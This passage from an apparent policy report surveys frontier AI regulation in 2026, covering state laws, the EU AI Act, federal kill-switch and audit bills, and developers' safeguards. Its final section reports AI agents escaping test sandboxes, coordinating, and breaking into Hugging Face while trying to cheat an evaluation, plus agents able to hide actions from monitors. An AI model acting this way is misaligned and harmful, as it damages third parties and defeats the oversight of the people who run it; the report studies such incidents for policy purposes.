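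A better argument is that the public loses out when a useful technology is delayed. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, blames safety campaigners for defeating two federal bills in 2017 that would have helped driverless cars spread. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths. If driverless cars had carried 5% of traffic throughout that period and never had a fatal crash, about 14,000 fewer people would have died. That is far below the total, but still a very large loss from delay.

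The comparison with AI is imperfect because regulators can compare driverless cars with human drivers by counting crashes per mile, but have no such measure for an AI catastrophe. A review of a few weeks also does much less harm than nearly a decade of inaction. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks a catastrophe unlikely and is wary of new regulation, but calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to make developers deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own research, since public use may not reveal the dangers of giving it access to a laboratory's systems.

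### State laws and foreign rivals

Many opponents said that Washington should regulate AI instead of the states. OpenAI took this position on SB 1047. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work. Lofgren and Eshoo also preferred federal regulation, and their view carries some weight because both had defended other California laws, including its privacy rules, against preemption (being overridden by federal law). They also pointed out that people in California could download a model released in another state.

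GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* quotes Wiener's reply that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be the better regulator but doubted it would act in time. Newsom also accepted that California might need its own law.

The final bill exempted work for the federal government where its requirements would strictly conflict with a contract. It also did not apply where federal law preempted it, but this concession changed almost nothing because federal law would have prevailed anyway. In December 2025, Trump gave opponents more help by creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws and ordering officials to use $42 billion in broadband funding to discourage such laws, according to *Three Calls*. The article notes that many legal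 scholars doubt he can override state laws without Congress.

The May order partly tested this objection, since a company that opposed SB 1047 because it wanted one national system should have found a federal order easier to accept. OpenAI did support the order. Meta had complained in 2024 that California would fragment regulation, but Zuckerberg reportedly intervened against a voluntary federal review. Conflict between state laws can't explain his opposition. He may have disliked the 90 days or feared that the review would become compulsory.

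Trump gave only the objection about foreign rivals as his reason for cancelling the order. CalChamber had made the same argument in 2024, warning that a weaker California would let countries with different rules dominate AI. Frazier and Thierer add that China has treated driverless cars as a strategic industry with consistent national policies, and has caught up with the United States. Because China regulates the industry heavily, their example supports a single clear law better than it supports no law.

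The objection that a 90-day review would reduce the United States' lead over China probably influenced federal policy in 2026 more than any other, although nobody in the dispute showed how much of its lead the country would lose. A three-month lead might disappear if every new model waited the full 90 days, but the country would still be well ahead if it had started with a two-year lead.

### Open models

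A duty to prevent misuse or shut a model down may discourage developers from releasing its weights, since they can't control the copies. Lofgren argued in a letter to Wiener that companies would stop publishing models if they were liable for misuse by others, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Smaller companies and universities depend on those models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI, as quoted by CalChamber (2024). Li had recently co-founded an AI company, but her point about academic research doesn't depend on that.

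This objection produced the most specific amendments. Under the final text, a developer had to be able to shut down a copy of its model only if it controlled that copy. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (training an existing model further) had no duties as a developer. A developer was also not responsible for harm that its model had not materially helped to cause.

Those changes largely answered the complaint about kill switches, but the underlying conflict remained because the original developer still had to consider, before releasing a model, how others might modify it. If a few thousand dollars' worth of fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from a dangerous model, reasonable care might well mean not publishing the weights, which supporters of the bill would say is its purpose.

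The amendments also left a drafting problem. The final bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Taken literally, that definition excludes the cheap modifications that worry safety researchers most. The drafters presumably meant something else, but the wording gives some support to critics who called the bill vague.

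### Whether large companies gain

The Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by Google, Amazon and Meta, told the Senate committee that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers by treating models built on theirs more favourably than new ones. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that if a law covered only a few large companies, those companies would have the most influence over how officials applied it. According to Lee, Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to bring about regulation that suited it.

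Google, Meta and OpenAI evidently didn't expect SB 1047 to benefit them enough to support it. Anthropic's qualified approval is consistent with both Sacks's theory and a sincere concern about catastrophe, but its letter asked for fewer burdens on developers. The bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all startups at the time.

One concession to business complaints may have hurt small companies. An early version of the bill required cloud providers and frontier developers to publish uniform prices, so that they couldn't favour their own partners. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted this to help startups compete. Wiener removed the requirement after both startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences.

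Large companies can also influence legislation by spending on elections. *Three Calls* says a $140 million network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums, backed the opposition to SB 1047. It cites its own earlier article rather than a campaign filing, and the timing looks wrong. Leading the Future, the one super PAC it names, began only in August 2025, almost a year after the veto. The group did run advertisements attacking a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Such campaigns may deter other legislators, but their effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary lobbying at the same time.

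### Opposition to any duty, or to one design

Many opponents of SB 1047 accepted some regulation. Lofgren and Eshoo supported its whistleblower protections and public reporting, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce saw an "important and appropriate role" for government. Sacks went further and rejected even a voluntary review. A legislature can win over opponents who accept some regulation by amending a bill or designing a better federal law, but it can only outvote opponents who share Sacks's position.

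Some developers changed their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, in 2024. In May 2026 it endorsed outside audits for the first time, in an Illinois bill, according to *Three Calls*. The Illinois duty is easier to meet because the auditor checks the company's safety framework, not the model. Musk publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024 but later reportedly intervened against the much weaker federal order.

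In Massachusetts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted some outside scrutiny but disagreed about how often it should happen. Anthropic backed evaluation every four months, while OpenAI and Google opposed that and preferred an annual audit. Evaluation every four months suits the pace at which developers replace their models, but it would triple the demand for auditors, who are scarce.

Anthropic's own change is clearest in its draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. In 2024 the company objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred, but its draft would let a federal judge halt a model because of the risk alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and report any risk above the draft's thresholds within 72 hours. Anthropic's 2024 letter had already suggested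 that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years, once best practices were better established.

The draft's damage threshold is $1 billion, twice the $500 million in SB 1047, but its casualty threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is more precise than SB 1047's "mass casualties". The draft would also make the Commerce Department the only federal body able to seek a halt.

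Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, wants more than this. In September 2026 it signed a letter to Senate leaders demanding that government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, that audits be compulsory and independent, and that states remain free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Anthropic's draft includes regular outside evaluation but would allow a model to be halted only in extreme cases, so a developer whose practices were poor, but not yet that dangerous, could keep its model on sale.

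The draft also lets developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment doesn't affect the evaluators' independence. Lorica warns that credit rating agencies gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling them paid for the ratings. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. Although he describes himself as a sceptic, he also supports compulsory security for training systems, monitoring for unauthorised agent activity and reports of serious incidents.

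## What has been required so far, and on what schedule

As of December 2026, none of the three American states with frontier AI laws required developers to run misuse classifiers, monitor agents or keep a shutdown capability. Those laws mostly make developers publish what they do, though Illinois will also make large developers hire an auditor from 2028. The European Union requires more, but gives developers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

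### Three state laws from one template

California's SB 53 supplied much of the wording for the other two. It requires transparency reports and safety frameworks. Developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law lets developers amend their frameworks, so they can change their commitments if a tool proves unreliable. A company that weakens its promise about a classifier, for example, must publish the amended framework and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state government's approval.

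New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with that of California's law. The remaining differences include a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

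Illinois added the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 after the state's House had passed it unanimously, according to Mondaq. From January 2028, large developers must have a yearly audit by a third party, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report and give the state a copy on request. On the day the House voted, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a company gains little by moving its headquarters.

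An annual audit can easily cover a model that the developer has already replaced. If a company releases a new model every January, May and September, an auditor reviewing 2028 in early 2029 would examine three models when a fourth was already on sale. Safeguards can change even faster, as when Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier after two months. The auditor can still check whether the company kept its promises and acted on warnings, since a company's practices change more slowly than its models, but customers can't rely on the published summary as an assessment of the current model.

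Illinois, which will require developers to hire auditors, also tells those auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Hardly any such standards exist yet for frontier AI, so Illinois is leaving them to a profession that is still forming. California has one law to create a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) and another to set standards for them (SB 813), but it does not require developers to hire auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Governor Newsom has brought both laws forward.

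| Law and duty | Who must comply | First date | Existing models | Largest penalty | If the tool proves unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: transparency report, safety framework | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework only above $500 million revenue | January 2026 | Framework applies; report only for new or substantially modified models | $1 million per violation | Developer can amend its framework and publish reasons |
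| New York RAISE Act: much the same | Large developers, as in California | January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Much the same |
| Illinois SB 315: yearly outside audit | Large developers, as in California | January 2028 | No general exemption, since the duty falls on the company | Civil penalties sought by the attorney general | Auditor can report it; the law sets no error rate |
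| EU AI Act: documentation; evaluation and risk reduction for the most capable models | Developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Until August 2027 if on the market before August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Developer must still reduce the risk, by a method it chooses |
| EU AI Act: marking of AI-made content | Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video | August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 if on the market before August 2026 | Same | Marks need be reliable only as far as is technically feasible |

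The number of regulated models will grow even without new legislation. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. Far fewer companies should face the heavier duties, because of the revenue threshold.

### How the EU treats products already on the market

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules and deadlines for general-purpose models and for the systems people use, such as chatbots built on those models.

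The EU requires all developers of general-purpose AI models to adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and business customers. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. All these duties applied immediately to models first put on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

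The Commission's guidelines ease this retrofit requirement. A developer doesn't have to retrain an old model, or make it unlearn data, to correct past actions it can no longer undo, but it has to disclose and justify the gap. The guidelines also treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's life, so a developer might argue that an updated version of a model from early 2025 keeps the 2027 deadline. That would give it a reason to keep updating an old model instead of training a new one.

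The extra time matters mainly for released weights, as with other exemptions for existing products. By August 2027, every model with the later deadline will be at least two years old. A developer can withdraw any hosted model it still sells, but for released weights it can do little more than write the missing documents. The Act also exempts freely licensed models from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

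The duty to mark AI-made content applies to the AI system and began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed February 2027, but legislators chose the earlier date. A company that launched a chatbot in March 2025 therefore had to mark its output by December 2026, but has until August 2027 to document the underlying model. Requiring marking before documentation is reasonable if the company hosts the chatbot, because it can mark new output without changing the model much.

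The marking rule is unusual because it openly allows for a tool that doesn't work well. Marks have to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and regulators must take account of cost and the state of the art. A provider whose watermark doesn't survive translation could plausibly defend itself by showing that nobody else's does either. As watermarks improve, providers will have to meet a higher standard under the same wording.

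On 2 December 2026, the transition period for marking ended, and new EU bans took effect on AI-made child sexual abuse material and on intimate images of people who haven't consented. The Omnibus left the August 2027 deadline unchanged. Its longest postponements went to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, who now have until December 2027 or August 2028, partly because the technical standards for those systems weren't ready. EU legislators thus accepted, for those systems, an objection that opponents of SB 1047 had raised in California.

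### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed federal proposal. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since then except its referral to two House committees. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

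The bill has three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and have a yearly audit of whether it followed the framework. The duties of a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, would include continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organization. A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds for a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had almost no revenue would stay in the lowest one.

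The licensed assessor would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which goes further than the yearly audit. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the assessor would have another seven to judge the response. If the assessor concluded that a new capability or a change to a model had made an earlier finding invalid, it would have seven days to report this. This would largely solve the problem of audits covering models that have already been replaced, if the assessor notices the change.

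Unlike the Illinois audit, this duty has no fixed starting date. Very large developers would have to hire an assessor within a year of the government licensing the first one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due that August, and frameworks and yearly audits by March 2028. If the government issued the first licence in January 2028, developers could wait until January 2029 to hire an assessor, and the first report might not arrive until that summer. Tying the deadline to the first licence is sensible, since a fixed date could arrive before anyone was able to do the work, but the year would begin for every very large developer even if that first assessor had room for only one client.

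The bill would also require the department to revoke an assessor's licence if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out to fall short. In the second case, the assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had recommended an adequate fix and the developer had ignored it. These rules would give assessors a reason to keep up with the technology, but also to recommend more fixes than necessary. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because methods can then change as models do.

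Assessors would apply a very demanding standard. A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and could contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

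A developer could also fail the standard without paying a fine. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for refusing to hire an assessor, denying it access, or missing or falsifying reports, but not for receiving a damning assessment if the company responds on time. The department could write rules that require corrective action, and it could halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the main pressure would come from publishing the report, which the company may redact.

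### What would happen to the state laws

The sponsors have changed their minds about preemption twice. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption in the July bill had no time limit but covered only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as the preemption clause's targets.

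On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that changes this to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

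A federal floor is simple to apply when laws differ by a single number. The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would replace California's 15 days, but a state could still require 48 hours. Illinois's law is harder to classify. Its yearly audit is less frequent than the federal assessments, but it would also apply to a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent too little on AI to count as large under the federal bill. Developers wouldn't know whether to compare whole laws or individual duties until a court ruled.

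The technology industry would lose much of what it wanted from a federal law. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at a conference on 1 December for one standard for companies in all 50 states. At the same event, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia still objected to the three-year version, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection would apply even more to the July bill, which would have blocked the states indefinitely.

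### Who could switch a model off

Several proposals would let officials order a developer to stop a model. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn that lawmakers haven't made clear who would give the order, what the developer would have to switch off or when the order would be justified.

The federal bills differ on who decides. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce would decide under the FRONTIER Act, and a judge would decide under Anthropic's draft. Congress would have to reconcile the AI Kill Switch Act with the FRONTIER Act before passing both, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risks unless another law expressly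 referred to it.

They also differ on when an order is justified. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The U.S. House of Representatives bill on kill switches requires that an incident has already happened, but its threshold is much lower, at ten deaths or $100 million in damage from a system's unintended conduct. An incident would also qualify if a system hid an action from a monitor or resisted a shutdown, even if nobody was hurt. Incidents during structured testing don't count, which could cause arguments if an AI agent broke out of a test and attacked somebody else's computers.

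The bill would give Homeland Security 90 days to require the shutdown capability and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore have to build the capability before they see the standards. The bill would forgive technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but it would be odd to excuse a shutdown that failed in an emergency. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an emergency order.

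An appeal would be quick but rather one-sided. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the appeal would fail and the company could go to court. The FRONTIER Act offers companies more protection. An emergency order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it, and the government would have to justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one. But a provisional order could last 45 days, and courts mostly couldn't review it until a final order replaced it.

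The federal government already has one way to switch off a model, which it used on Fable 5 in June. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, without public consultation. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, objects that the government published no threshold or technical finding and gave Anthropic no way to contest the order's scope. The FRONTIER Act would address most of his complaints, but it might not have prevented the June order. The Commerce Secretary cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the model, and a future Secretary could argue that this ground is distinct from imminent catastrophic risk.

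### What a shutdown would stop

A company can fairly easily switch off a model it hosts. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that disconnecting users from a data centre is enough, whereas switching off a model on someone's own device requires a remote connection that the owner can block. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that large services run in many data centres with backup systems designed to keep them running, so engineers have to plan the shutdown in advance.

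Stopping an agent is harder because it combines a model with a "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told the Arizona Daily Star (*AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*) that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, running on several computers at once. If one developer cuts it off, the harness can switch to a model from another company or country. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

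That sets the standard too high. If an agent is dangerous because of what one exceptional model can do, removing that model greatly reduces the danger, even if the harness keeps running on a weaker one. His argument is much stronger when several companies sell equally capable models, or when the agent runs on released weights. An order to one developer would then achieve little, and the government would need to reach every supplier at about the same time.

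A shutdown also harms people who have nothing to do with the danger. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says businesses could lose whole workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects small companies to suffer most, because they can't afford to keep several models ready. The June order cut off British customers without warning. These harms are a good reason for the gentler measures both bills allow, such as suspending some accounts or a single capability. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government restrict a model only where particular safeguards were missing, so a developer with a working classifier could keep part of its service running.

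In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use a kill switch in time. He also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Customers have little reason to choose a model because its maker can turn it off, so there is probably little competition on shutdown capability to lose. Reason also reports fears that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models. The text its sponsor posted is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed that incident, so drafting had at least begun by then.

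Another proposal in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents. An AI Emergency Button Act reached the House in late September. ITPro reports that about a week earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name.

### The recommendations of Newsom's panel

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a shutdown capability. On 18 September 2026 he set up an expert panel and asked it to consider the same requirement. Its four members were former White House science official Alondra Nelson, Stanford political scientist Rob Reich, former Google and Twitter executive Jason Goldman, and Gillian Hadfield, who has long argued for licensed private regulators. They reported in November.

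The panel recommends that large developers demonstrate they can shut their models down in an emergency. That is stricter than the federal bill, which requires companies to maintain the capability but doesn't itself require a demonstration. State officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. California, like Congress, would have to decide what evidence justifies an order. It would also have to decide whether a company must stop the model everywhere or only for Californians. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality in June, and separating them reliably by state might be just as hard.

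The panel's proposals for auditors address a weakness in the Illinois law. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the company. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the labs". The panel wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning evaluations itself. If the state assigned them, developers couldn't choose lenient auditors, but the state would have to match scarce experts to developers, and a poor match could delay a release.

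The panel would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours and let government limit the use of AI to design AI. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for a public computing cluster. The surcharge seems an odd choice while auditors are scarce, because it would make each audit more expensive.

None of this is binding yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's emphasis on independent evaluation.

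### A plan or a series of compromises

The laws and proposals seem to follow a sequence. California required disclosure, Illinois added an audit, and the FRONTIER Act would have assessors judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve a particular result. Ziosi and colleagues write in a Carnegie report that California's disclosure law, SB 53, was meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that later policies could be based on it. They trace this approach to an expert report that California published in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed the law.

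Their account deserves some caution because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 report and is partly describing his own idea. He also now works for Anthropic. The experts plausibly had a plan, but it is less clear that legislators followed it.

The history of the bills fits compromise better. Disclosure came first in California and New York because the stricter duties were dropped. In 2024, California's legislature passed a single bill with a required result, yearly audits and shutdown capability, then turned to disclosure after the veto. SB 53 still had a compulsory audit in the summer of 2025, but legislators removed it before passage. New York's bill had a required result until it was removed in negotiations with Governor Hochul.

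Illinois also acted before evidence from California was available. Its legislature passed the audit requirement in May 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for five months and California's first annual summary of reported incidents was not due until January 2027. OpenAI's support and a template that other states had already accepted probably did more to get the requirement passed than anything regulators had learned from disclosure.

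A deliberate sequence would also set conditions for moving to the next step. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by tying the assessment duty to the first licence and requiring a yearly government report on whether there are enough assessors. SB 53 has officials review its definitions every year but sets no condition for moving on to audits or required results. Developers therefore can't easily predict when a stricter duty will arrive, and may reasonably put off investing in a tool until one does.

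Whatever the origin of disclosure requirements, they could still produce the evidence for a better law, depending on what developers have to disclose. The three state laws require summaries of risk assessments and largely let companies choose the measurements. None specifically requires a misuse classifier's false-positive or false-negative rate, so developers could report for years without providing the figures a legislator would need to set a limit on either.

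## What the incidents of 2026 changed in developers' safeguards

In early 2026, most safety tools at frontier developers depended on the developers' own promises, and two leading companies had made those promises easier to escape. In February, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its safety framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both clauses make a company's safeguards depend on its competitors, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict.

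Developers were also accepting more outside scrutiny. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning, though no law required it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. To find the limits of the models' abilities, it switched off the classifiers that normally stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month. It relied instead on isolating each agent in a "sandbox", a closed-off virtual computer meant to keep the agent away from the internet and other agents.

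The isolation failed, and agents found each other, reached the internet and, from 11 July, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data and internal credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private data.

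Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got it, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring system worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

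Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. They didn't examine how OpenAI detected the breach, so the timing below is based on OpenAI's own account.

An agent left its first note for other agents on 12 May, and on 26 May another reached the internet without permission. An internal OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't learn how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. A security alert on 19 July started the investigation that uncovered the attack. This was 54 days after the first unauthorised internet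 access and eight days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and had announced it on 16 July.

OpenAI already used monitors to read its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this behaviour. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the improved monitors raise.

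Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It reported a fourth case in September.

### What the developers added and stopped

OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers every internal or external use of tools. When the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alert that takes two hours to rule out can therefore stop legitimate work for an hour and a half.

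OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause both to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

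In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. The agents found several, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. OpenAI mentions significant costs and delays to its research but gives no figures.

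Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Halting the evaluations reduced the danger to outsiders but also meant Anthropic learned less about its models' hacking abilities.

| Developer | Change | Date | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wider monitoring of tool use | Announced 26 August | In force, by its own account |
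| OpenAI | Two-week pause in training models for release | Announced in August | Ended |
| OpenAI | 11-day pause in training its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Ended after repairs |
| OpenAI | Training environments without internet access | Described on 23 October | In use, by its own account |
| Anthropic | Halt to external cyber evaluations | Announced 31 August | Described as lasting several weeks |
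| Anthropic | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Pledged 12 September | METR's access began by 15 October |
| OpenAI | The same | Pledged 12 September | Four narrower agreements signed on 16 November |

Outsiders have confirmed little of what developers say they changed. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

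### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic started a month later with METR, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but don't see users' data, legal material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can ask it to redact information in categories agreed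 beforehand.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

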